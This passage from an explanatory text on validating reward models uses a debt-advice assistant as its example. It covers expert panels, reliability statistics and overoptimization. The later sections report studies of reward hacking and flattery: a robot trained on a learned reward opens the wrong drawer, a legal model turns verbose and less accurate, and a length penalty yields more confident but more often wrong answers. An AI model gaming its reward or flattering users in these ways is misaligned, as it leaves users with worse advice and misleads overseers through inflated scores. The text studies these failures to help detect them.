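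The order differed considerably from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which did much better on that benchmark, came last here, agreeing with the judge on only 24.9 percent of its selected pairs. The top model agreed on 91.6 percent. These rates don't measure how often either model is right about ordinary answers. Most of the selected pairs have one winning and one losing reward model, so the ten rates average about 50 percent whether the models are all excellent or all poor.

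Rescaling the scores can also affect which pairs the method selects. If a reward model normally gives scores between 0 and 10 but scores one strange answer at −90, a 5-point difference becomes 0.05 after rescaling instead of 0.5. The largest discrepancies between the two models would then mostly reflect the other model's strong preferences.

The judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. It agreed with the majority of three language-processing researchers on 94.5 percent of a sample of 200 pairs, which is good evidence that its verdicts weren't peculiar to AI. But those researchers may not judge debt advice the way a counsellor or a person in debt would.

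Luo and colleagues also trained a reward model further on 4,500 pairs selected this way. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8 to 59.9 percent, but its score on the part that tests whether an answer keeps to the question fell by more than 5 points. They don't report a comparison with 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, so the overall gain may have come just from more training data.

The method can't find a fault that all the reward models share. If two models both add 0.3 to B's score for its praise, the 0.3 cancels out when we subtract one model's score difference from the other's. The debt company could make the method more useful by training one reward model on first-reading comparisons and another on what users say three months later. Flattery should affect the first model more than the second, so pairs with answers like B would be among those the models disagree on most. Counsellors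 could then read a few hundred of these pairs, with the costs in front of them, instead of many thousands chosen at random.

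## Using expert panels

When counsellors read the answers on which two reward models disagree, they are acting as an *expert panel*, a group of people chosen to rate or define something by a fixed procedure. A panel can do three jobs for the debt company. It can judge whether the definition of usefulness covers everything it should. It can rate answers, so that the company can compare the reward model's scores with the panel's ratings in place of the missing reference objective. It can also settle individual cases in which other sources conflict. Someone good at one of these jobs may be poor at another. A counsellor with twenty years' experience will notice that a definition ignores rent arrears, but may not know which of two answers a frightened person would choose.

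### Voting on what a definition should cover

Suppose the company wants to add an indicator to its definition, that a useful answer leaves the decision to the person asking. It asks ten counsellors whether this is essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed summarising such votes in a *content validity ratio*:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the size of the panel and n is the number who vote "essential". The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. If eight of the ten counsellors call the indicator essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5, or 0.6.

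Lawshe's cut-off for a panel of ten is 0.62, so the indicator just fails. Lawshe didn't explain how his colleague Lowell Schipper had calculated the cut-offs, but Ayre and Scally (2014) reproduced them in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*. Each cut-off is meant to be the lowest ratio that experts voting by coin toss would reach no more than 5 percent of the time. For panels of ten or more, Schipper apparently used an approximation, which for ten experts gives (1.645 × √10 + 1)/10 = 0.62.

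Ayre and Scally calculated the exact probabilities. Ten tossed coins show eight or more heads 5.5 percent of the time (56/1,024) and nine or more 1.1 percent of the time (11/1,024). The indicator therefore needs nine votes, which is a ratio of 0.80. Both cut-offs lead to the same decision because a panel of ten can't produce a ratio between 0.6 and 0.8. Another team's recalculation in 2012 would have accepted eight votes, which Ayre and Scally attribute to a misread spreadsheet function.

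Panels of five to seven must be unanimous, while a panel of 20 needs 15 votes and a panel of 40 needs 26. Adding a member sometimes raises the required share of votes. For example, a panel of 13 needs 77 percent, and a panel of 14 needs 79 percent.

The cut-off also depends on how we define chance. The counsellors have three options, so a careless one might vote "essential" a third of the time instead of half. Eight votes would then happen by chance only 0.3 percent of the time, and even seven would be enough. In either case, passing shows only that the counsellors weren't voting at random. They also vote only on what the company lists, so the company should first ask them to write down what useful advice has to include.

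Another common measure, the content validity index, is the share of experts who rate an item as relevant. To score a whole set of items, some researchers average these shares, and others use the share of items that every expert rated relevant. *The content validity index* (2006) found that nurse researchers used both methods, and that it wasn't always possible to tell which one they had used. The two methods can give very different results. If five counsellors review ten items and each rates a different two as irrelevant, the average is 0.80, but the share of items that everyone rated relevant is zero.

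### Panel diagnosis

Medicine has long used expert panels to stand in for a missing reference standard. No single test establishes beyond doubt that someone has dementia or heart failure, so researchers evaluating a new test often ask several doctors to decide from all the other evidence which patients have the disease. They then compare the new test's results with the panel's decisions.

In a study of fainting, *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, the researchers accepted a diagnosis if the treating doctor, a research doctor and a year of follow-up all pointed to it. A committee of three outside specialists (a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist) reviewed the other cases. The committee's diagnosis stood if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third made no diagnosis. The specialists then met to discuss the remaining cases.

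This saves the specialists' time, but the committee never sees a mistake that both doctors make and the follow-up doesn't reveal. The debt company would have the same problem if it sent its panel only the cases on which raters and the reward model disagree. The panel would miss cases where the two agree because flattery raised both their scores. The company could catch some of these by also sending the panel a random sample of undisputed cases.

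Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that used panel diagnosis, most often for psychiatric disorders and heart disease. Their main finding is how little the studies reported:

| What the study reported | Studies out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Number of panel members | 63 |
| How the panel handled disagreements | 29 |
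| A figure for the panel's reproducibility | 17 |
| Comparison with another way of diagnosing the disease | 10 |
| All the key information about the panel | 14 |

So most of these studies gave no evidence that the same panel would reach the same diagnoses twice, or that its members agreed before they conferred. Reporting didn't improve over time. The number of studies using panels seems to be growing, and a later review by Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, covers 318. The typical panel still had three members, and 13 percent of the studies didn't give the panel's size. In 97 studies, the test being evaluated was software, such as an AI system. *The LEADING guideline* now sets reporting standards for expert panels, because none of the established guidelines for medical studies covered them fully.

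### Running the panel

Bertens and colleagues advise researchers to cover every relevant field, to have the same members judge all the cases if possible, and to choose an odd number if the panel will vote. They think a panel needs more than three members for diagnoses that are difficult by definition. The debt company might choose five people, including a counsellor, someone who has worked for a lender and someone who has been in debt. None of them should have helped build the reward model or write the instructions for its raters.

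The panel shouldn't see the reward model's scores. A panel that knows the result of the test it is helping to evaluate may give that result too much weight, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Bertens and colleagues call this *incorporation bias*. They also point out that hiding an informative result can make the panel's judgment worse. Two of the 81 studies dealt with this by *staged unblinding*, in which the panel decides once without the result and again with it. Suppose the company's panel gives an answer 40 out of 100, learns that the reward model gave it 85, and changes its rating to 60. The company should compare the reward model's 85 with the panel's original 40. The 20-point shift shows how much the score influenced the panel.

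Hiding the scores doesn't help if the panel and the reward model share the same assumptions. *Reply to Schouten et al* concedes that a set of criteria for chronic pain and the panel judgment it was compared with rest on similar concepts, which may have inflated the agreement between them. If the company took its rating instructions from a manual that all counsellors learn from, its raters and its panel would tend to agree about anything in the manual, including its mistakes.

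Panel members should rate each case alone before they discuss it. Suppose each of three counsellors picks the better answer 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority is then right 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), but they are unanimous in only 37 percent of cases. If they instead talk first, and the other two always adopt the first speaker's answer, they are unanimous every time but right only 70 percent of the time. Judging the panel by its agreement would therefore favor the less accurate procedure.

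The *Delphi* method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, removes some of this pressure because nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in person. Members answer separately, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Members can then revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds.

Delphi can still produce agreement without anyone learning more about the answer being rated. Suppose five members rate an answer 30, 35, 40, 50 and 80, and the coordinator tells them that the average is 47. If each member moves halfway towards the average, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings falls from 50 points to 25, and after another round to 12.5, while the average stays at 47. If one member had instead pointed out that the answer misstates the lender's fee, the others would have had a reason to change their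 ratings.

Bertens and colleagues say that panel members can influence one another for better or worse, and that researchers don't yet know whether group decisions are better than individual ones. The debt company could test this for its own panel by keeping the ratings from before and after the discussion and checking which better predict what users choose a day later.

The company also needs to decide in advance what to do when disagreement remains. In one of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, the researchers counted the disease as absent in such cases. Leaving disputed cases out makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the panel is unanimous on 70 of 100 pairs of answers and split on 30, and the reward model matches the panel on 90 percent of the unanimous pairs and 60 percent of the split ones. Its accuracy is 90 percent if the company drops the split pairs,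 but 81 percent across all 100. The company should publish both figures, along with the number of split votes.

### The reliability of a panel's average

When several people rate the same items on a scale, the *intraclass correlation* shows how reliable their ratings are. It comes in several versions. The one that suits a panel divides the variance of the ratings into three parts. Part of it comes from real differences between the items, as the average member would see them. Another part comes from differences in strictness, since some members give everything low marks. The rest is error, which includes members' personal tastes and their changes of mind. For a single member,

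reliability = V(items) / (V(items) + V(strictness) + V(error)).

For the average of k members,

reliability = V(items) / (V(items) + (V(strictness) + V(error)) / k).

Suppose the ratings have a variance of 300 from differences between the answers, 100 from differences in the counsellors' strictness, and 100 from error. One counsellor's ratings then have a reliability of 300/500, or 0.60. The average of three counsellors' ratings has a reliability of 300/(300 + 200/3), or 0.82, and the average of six has 0.90. Averaging raises reliability because strict and lenient counsellors partly cancel out, as do their separate errors, while the differences between the answers remain.

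As with one person's repeated ratings, a bias that all the members share counts as a real difference between the answers, so it may even raise reliability. Reliability also depends on which answers the company includes. If the company leaves out the obviously bad ones, so that V(items) falls from 300 to 100, the reliability of a single counsellor falls from 0.60 to 0.33, even though the counsellor is just as careful.

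Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) relied on panels throughout *Agent-ValueBench*, a benchmark that tests which values an AI agent favours when it carries out a task. Its 4,335 tasks are set in 394 simulated environments, and each task can bring two values into conflict, such as loyalty and fairness. Three psychologists rated a sample of 60 environments and 120 tasks from 1 to 5 on qualities such as realism. They first practised on a batch that didn't count, and they didn't see any automatic scores.

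The reliability of the three psychologists' average rating was 0.82 for environments and 0.78 for tasks. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one psychologist's ratings would have had a reliability of only about 0.60 and 0.54, so anyone who repeats the study with a single psychologist should expect these lower figures.

The panel rated the environments 4.39 on average and the tasks 4.34. High ratings were likely, though, because psychologists had already reviewed every item, removed 56 of 450 environments and 785 of 5,120 tasks, and repaired hundreds more. Dong and colleagues also report a content validity index of 0.982 for the scoring rules, averaged across items and measured after revision. A rating of "adequate, minor revision required" counts as acceptance in that index, which drops to 0.874 if only the top rating, "usable as-is", counts.

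A blind test provides better evidence, because the benchmark could easily have failed it. Each task comes with two example runs, one for each value. Six psychologists read 240 of these runs without labels and said which value each one expressed. They chose the value the designers intended in 93.8 percent of their 1,440 judgments, and the majority did so for 228 of the 240 runs. This shows that the designers' idea of loyalty is clear to other psychologists who have the definition in front of them. People affected by the agent's actions might still interpret those actions differently.

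Dong and colleagues used a panel of three psychologists to check an AI judge. The panel and the judge both scored 100 runs, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.91 with the psychologists' average. That average had a reliability of 0.86, so even a perfect judge would be expected to reach only about 0.93 (√0.86). But the psychologists had to apply the written scoring rules exactly, so their agreement with the judge is good evidence that it follows the rules as a psychologist would, not that the rules are right.

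These calculations are impossible when each expert rates something different. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether a language model could help write detailed definitions of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. For each concept, they compared three definitions: one from a single prompt, one from a group of AI agents that imitated a Delphi panel, and one from a published paper. A different specialist for each concept spent about 15 hours scoring its three definitions from 1 to 5.

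The specialist on hate-based rhetoric gave the single-prompt definition of that concept 1 for clarity, while the specialist on empathy gave the single-prompt definition of empathy 4. The empathy definition may have been clearer, or its specialist may have been more generous, and with only one expert per concept there is no way to tell which. Both specialists were also co-authors of the paper, and full blinding wasn't feasible because they could often recognise from the style how a definition had been produced.

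Agarwal and colleagues treat the scores as a way to find strengths and weaknesses, and they call for a larger review by outside experts and affected people. The specialists' comments, which don't depend on a common scale, are more useful than the scores. For example, the specialists found that one AI-written definition was circular because it explained "race/ethnicity" as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". A company with only two experts to consult would do better to ask them to identify faults than to give scores.

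### Whether anyone is an expert on what other people want

Under the debt company's definition, usefulness depends on what the user would choose. A critic could object that counsellors are experts on debt but that nobody is an expert on what other people want.

Research on interviews partly supports the critic. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, had six experts, including anthropologists and economists, identify the most prominent values in 12 two-hour interviews with residents of China. The experts' agreement was 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers treated the majority's top three values for each interview as the truth.

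They then compared each expert with the verdict of the other five. On a scale from 0 to 100, the experts' average overlap was 58.2, and the best of four language models scored 56.6. If both lists have three values, a score of 58 means they share about 1.7. Two random lists drawn from the ten possible values would share 0.9 on average. The experts were clearly detecting something real in the interviews, or at least something they had all learned to look for. But they often disagreed, and the majority's verdict isn't the same as the interviewees' own account of what matters to them. All four models chose "security" more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest the models may have noticed something the experts overlooked, or may be biased. The majority vote can't show which is true, but the interviewees might have been able to say.

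Training in the study of values doesn't remove the disagreement. For *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis‑Münstermann and colleagues (2026) organised 66 specialists to mark the values expressed in news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, and 21 senior specialists to review the results and settle disputes. They cite earlier research in which experts agreed only slightly more than non-experts, by about 0.10 on a scale like the one Kostina and colleagues used. They still prefer experts because experts apply the psychological theory behind the categories more consistently. That is a good reason when the task is to apply a theory, but applying a theory consistently doesn't make experts better at knowing what a particular person wants.

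One reply to the critic is to ask experts only about coverage and consequences. The woman's payday loan costs her 15 dollars if she repays it on payday and 90 if she renews it five times, while answer A costs her 30. A counsellor may know that a third of borrowers in her position renew five times. If the rest repay on payday, the loan costs 40 dollars on average (⅔ × 15 + ⅓ × 90), which is more than answer A. If only one borrower in five renewed, the two would cost the same on average. The counsellor can supply the renewal rate, but it is for the woman to decide whether avoiding an unpleasant phone call is worth the risk.

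Experts can also judge consequences after the fact. *Symptom checkers*, a critique of how researchers test apps that advise people about their symptoms, describes a panel of doctors who learn how each case turned out and then decide what the right advice would have been. This "delayed-type" reference needs follow-up of every patient, including those the app told to stay home. The debt company's panel could review cases after three months in the same way, but it would have to be careful about hindsight, since sensible advice can still turn out badly.

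Consequences are hard to separate entirely from wants, because somebody has to choose which consequences to mention. A counsellor who lists fees and credit records but leaves out shame has already made a judgement about what matters to the user. Deciding what an answer must cover involves the same kind of judgement. Ten counsellors might well vote that leaving the decision to the user is not essential, and the users might disagree.

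The other reply is to put the people affected on the panel. People in debt can describe their own wants with more authority than any counsellor, and the workshops on erasure showed that such people notice gaps in a definition. But each of them can speak only for themselves. A few counsellors can estimate the cost of a loan well because they are all estimating the same thing, whereas debtors want different things, so a few of them can't represent thousands. Suppose 60 percent of users would choose answer A and the rest answer B. In a panel of ten randomly chosen users, A would have only a 63 percent chance of winning a majority, B would have a 17 percent chance, and otherwise they would tie. To estimate the 60 percent to within about five points, the company would need to ask roughly 400 people. The panel members would also have to resemble the users, and people who can spare an afternoon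 for a panel may be in less trouble than those who can't.

The company could therefore use counsellors to check the facts, a small group of debtors to look for gaps in the definition, and a survey to find out how many people want what. It can also test the critic's claim. Before 200 users make their delayed choices, counsellors and former debtors could each predict which answer every user will pick. If the counsellors are right much more often than the former debtors, and more often than a rule such as "pick the cheaper option", they know something about what users want, and the company can use their ratings as a stand-in for users' choices. If the counsellors do no better than the rule, the company should stop treating their preferences as a measure of usefulness but keep consulting them on facts such as what loans cost.

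## Testing the objective in the use it will be put to

Suppose the counsellors predict users' choices well, and the reward model's scores agree with the counsellors' ratings. This evidence covers only the answers the assistant writes today. If the company uses the score only to sort drafts for a counsellor, overrated answers do little harm because they are rare. Training the assistant to maximise the score changes its answers and favours any kind that the score overrates, so overrated answers may become more common.

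### How training finds the answers a score overrates

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three possible outputs, one of them rare. Here is a version for debt advice, with invented figures. Before training, the assistant gives a clear repayment plan 49 percent of the time, vague advice 49 percent of the time and empty praise 2 percent of the time. On a scale from 0 to 10, the usefulness of these answers is 8, 5 and 3, and their charm is 2, 2 and 10. The reward model mixes the two qualities:

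score = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × charm.

The scores are therefore 5.6, 3.8 and 5.8. Across the assistant's present answers, score and usefulness correlate at 0.88, which would satisfy most companies.

Training maximises the average score minus β times the drift from the original assistant. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. The best policy for this target multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger training:

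| | Plan | Vague advice | Praise | Average score | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 4.72 | 6.43 |
| β = 1 | 82% | 14% | 4% | 5.36 | 7.39 |
| β = 0.1 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 5.65 | 6.84 |
| β = 0.05 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 5.74 | 4.55 |

The score rises in every row, but usefulness rises only while training removes the vague advice, then falls as praise replaces the plan. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated it for reward models in 2023, though *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that their "ground truth" was another reward model.

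*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that usefulness can rise and then fall in this way, but it can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on which answers the score overrates, and a correlation of 0.88 doesn't show which ones those are.

### Errors that have nothing to do with value

The simplest case is a score that equals true value plus an independent error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome then depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose the answers' true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Compare two kinds of error. One is normal, also with a standard deviation of 1. The other is *heavy-tailed*, which means that the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Here the chance of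 an error above x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. If the company keeps only answers that score above some threshold, their average true value is:

| Score above | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 0.15 |

With normal errors, a stricter threshold always selects better answers. With heavy-tailed errors, strict selection ends up with answers hardly better than random ones.

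An answer can score 10 by having a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the even split is about e²⁵ times as likely, because two moderately unusual numbers are far more common than one extreme one. With the heavy-tailed errors, the error of 10 with no value is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split.

A penalty on drift doesn't solve this. In the heavy-tailed case, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. An assistant that gave such answers 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. With errors above a million, it would need to give such answers only once in 100,000 times for the same gain, and the KL divergence would be 0.0003. The average true value would barely change in either case.

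Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. The scores of ordinary text looked roughly normally distributed, although one model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If the best text they found had made up 1 percent of outputs, the KL divergence would have been 13.35 and the average score would have risen by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, but enormous scores don't seem easy to get from these models.

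The assumption of independence is less realistic. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, yet selection still fails. In debt advice, suppose raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but are erratic about mediocre ones, whose values lie between −1 and 1. An answer can then score 10 either by being superb, which almost never happens, or by being mediocre and getting a lucky error, which is much more common. However high the company sets the threshold, nearly all the answers above it will be mediocre. Kwa and colleagues think this sort of link between error and value explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization.

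### Two standard checks that can both pass

Making the reward model more accurate isn't enough to avoid these problems, as Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that a limit on a reward model's expected error does not generally guarantee low *regret*, the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best one. Suppose the debt model overrates one kind of answer by 10 points and is exactly right about all others. If the assistant writes that kind of answer once in 10,000 times, the model's average error is only 0.001 points. Training with a weak enough penalty could still make the assistant write that kind of answer almost every time.

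A second check is whether the trained system gets better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that a reward model can pass both checks while training on it makes a particular failure more common. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. Robometer looked accurate, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, but it also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. When the researchers instead used the simulator's own record of success as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures made up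 24 percent of trials after training on Robometer and 10 percent after training on the simulator's record.

Most of the robot's failures achieved nothing and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored almost as high as success. Training therefore replaced the low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings. The same pattern appears in the first row of training in the debt example, where β = 1. Average usefulness rises from 6.43 to 7.39, but the share of empty praise doubles.

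Luo and colleagues turned this explanation into a check that needs no training. An outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. They applied the rule to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube but could pick up a decoy instead. Before training, they predicted that the fault would grow in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

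The debt company can do the same by sorting a sample of its assistant's present answers into kinds and averaging the scores for each kind. Praise averages 5.8, against 4.72 overall, so the rule correctly predicts that praise will become more common. But this works only if somebody thinks to treat empty praise as a separate kind and the sample contains some.

### Training a new policy from scratch

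A reward model can also work well for one policy and badly for another. Ibarz and colleagues saw this when they froze their Atari rewards and trained new agents. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied it more systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained an agent and a reward model together, using simulated comparisons of the agent's behaviour. Then they froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and measured how both agents did on the true reward.

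In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the first agent practised, from one million to eight million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each practice length, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. With more practice, the first agent performed better but the new agents performed worse. The researchers suspect that when the first agent was well practised, almost all the comparisons were between good runs, so the reward model learned little about how to get from bad behaviour to good.

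They also tested a small world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons gave little information about it, and some reward models gave high scores to places there. Many of the new agents did much worse than the first agent, and some earned almost nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward models removed the problem, because the models rarely gave false high scores to the same places. Averaging made hardly any difference to the first agent, so a researcher who watched only that agent would not have known that it helped.

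These were simple simulations with known rewards, so the remedies may not carry over to language models, but the test does. The debt company could freeze its reward model, go back to the language model as it was before any preference training, and train a new assistant from that with the frozen reward model. It should repeat this with a second language model of different origin, because mismatched models did so badly when trained on RewardBench 2's reward models. People then have to judge the new assistants' answers, since there is no true reward to measure them by.

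### Comparing scores with fresh judgments as selection grows stronger

The company doesn't have to wait for a finished assistant to collect such judgments. It can have the assistant write several answers to each question, let the reward model pick one, and ask users a day later whether they prefer the pick or one of the others chosen at random. Giving the reward model more answers to choose from makes the selection stronger. With 400 users in each row, the results might be:

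| Answers to choose from | Average score of the pick | Users who prefer the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.1 | 62% |
| 16 | 6.0 | 68% |
| 64 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 256 | 7.1 | 57% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the difference between 68 and 66 could easily be due to chance. The drop from 68 to 57 is very unlikely to be. The company could safely let the reward model choose among 16 answers, but with 256 it is too likely to pick one it has overrated.

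Training can produce answers that the original assistant would not write in 256 attempts, so the company needs to repeat the comparison during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how early the learned score and accuracy can diverge. In a language model trained on legal questions, the learned score rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. Over the same steps, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

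People can't read answers every few minutes, so some researchers use stronger AI judges between rounds of human judgment. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three leading models from different developers and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Each model agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Both papers say their stronger judges are not ground truth. In the second paper, the stronger judges apply the same written criteria as the judge used in training, so they can't expose a fault in the criteria.

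### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

When the company finds that its score rewards something unwanted, such as length, it can subtract a penalty for it. Lamparth and colleagues warn that training may then exploit another fault instead, which they call *reward bias substitution*. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a leading reward model with the adjusted score

score = original score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

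With λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens shorter gains 4 points. They trained four models at each of three values of λ, for 600 steps each:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

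The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the models were also wrong more often and slightly more confident. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers attribute this to reward models tending to score confident answers as if they were better, and to the length penalty discouraging caveats that make an answer sound less sure.

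The harm is clearer than its cause. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers didn't measure whether the score's dependence on confidence grew during training. Shortening the answers may have damaged accuracy in some other way. The accuracy figure for λ = 8 is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 29 to 52 percent. The researchers tested only one reward model and one language model.

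Their more general result is a proof that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has worked, even if the tester knows every answer's true value. A simplified version uses a score that adds up length, praise and usefulness, each measured in standard deviations. The company removes length from the score. In its fixed test set, the three qualities are unrelated. In the answers of the assistant it is about to train, they may be related in different ways. With β = 1, removing length changes the trained assistant as follows:

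| Correlation of length with praise | Correlation of length with usefulness | Change in praise | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The correction succeeds in the first row, and in the second it also increases praise. In the third it replaces length with praise and makes the answers worse, and in the fourth it removes something correlated with usefulness. The test set looks the same in all four cases. The proof assumes that the test answers don't come from the assistant being trained. If they do, the company can estimate the effect of training by weighting each answer by e^(score/β), as in the first example, but this works badly when training changes the assistant a lot.

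Length and flattery may be linked in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A company that penalises length could therefore get more flattery, although the length penalty in the experiment had no clear effect on how often models gave in when a user questioned their answers.

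Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that a correction had worked. They recommend that developers use the corrected reward model to select answers from, or to train, at least two different language models. They also say developers should report changes in the answers' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their quality. Even then, the correction may have replaced the original bias with one the developer didn't measure.

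### Two shorter tests for agents

Training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It starts from pairs of recorded runs in which one run is better. The method trains a poor policy by imitating the worse runs, and uses the better runs to estimate how valuable each action is to an expert. It then improves the poor policy in small steps towards the expert, producing a series of policies whose order of quality is known. PPAC is the rank correlation between this order and the reward model's ranking of the same policies. If there are five policies and the reward model swaps the best two, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24), or 0.9.

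The researchers tested PPAC on rewards of known quality in a maze with a locked door and in HalfCheetah. They compared it with an older measure that looks only at pairs:

| Reward | Older measure, both tasks | PPAC, maze | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with harmless shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
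| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (maze) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC detects the partly wrong rewards, which the older measure misses. The bottom row is harder to interpret, because one would expect a random reward to score about 0 on average.

PPAC doesn't need the true reward, but it assumes that the better runs come from an expert who acts optimally under it. For the debt company, the "better" answers would be the ones its raters chose. If the raters like flattery, the series of policies will go from less to more flattering, and a reward model that rewards flattery will get a high PPAC. Wang and colleagues say a high PPAC supports a reward model only within the situations the recorded runs cover.

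Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, instead test the finished agent with a few questions chosen so that only an aligned agent can answer them all correctly. They call an agent aligned if, from every starting point, its behaviour scores within a chosen margin of the best possible under the tester's own reward function.

Suppose a tester cares about two things, money and phone calls, and would pay 20 dollars to avoid a call. An agent that cares about the same two things may be willing to pay a different amount. The tester asks whether it would pay 15 dollars to avoid a call, and then whether it would pay 25. If it answers yes and then no, the most it would pay is between 15 and 25 dollars. Two questions are enough if the agent never faces a choice that would change depending on where in that range its price falls. In a small grid with a goal, open ground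 and water, Brown and colleagues found two questions that are enough for any agent meeting their assumptions.

Those assumptions are strong. The agent must act rationally on a reward function that is a weighted sum of features it shares with the tester, and its answers must reflect that function. Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch single actions, because the agent might act differently the next time. When the tester's values are known only through preferences, the questions have to come from those preferences. In a driving simulation with a simulated tester, one six-question test classified every agent correctly, but in a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was right 72 percent of the time.

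A company that took its questions from flattered raters would still pass a flattering assistant.

### Following users over time

The most direct evidence comes from what happens to people who use the assistant. The company can randomly assign users to either the old assistant or one trained on the new score, then compare how well the two groups are doing three months later. Checking only whether users who got high-scoring answers did better could mislead, because easy questions may get both higher scores and better outcomes.

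People who drop out can reverse the result. Suppose each group has 1,000 users. In the new assistant's group, 600 reply after three months and 150 of them, or 25 percent, regret what they did. In the old assistant's group, 700 reply and 210 of them, or 30 percent, regret it. The new assistant seems better. But if half of its 400 missing users also have regrets, and the old assistant's missing users are like those who replied, the true figures are 35 percent for the new assistant and 30 percent for the old one. The company should phone a random sample of the missing users, and publish how bad the missing users' outcomes would have to be to overturn the result.

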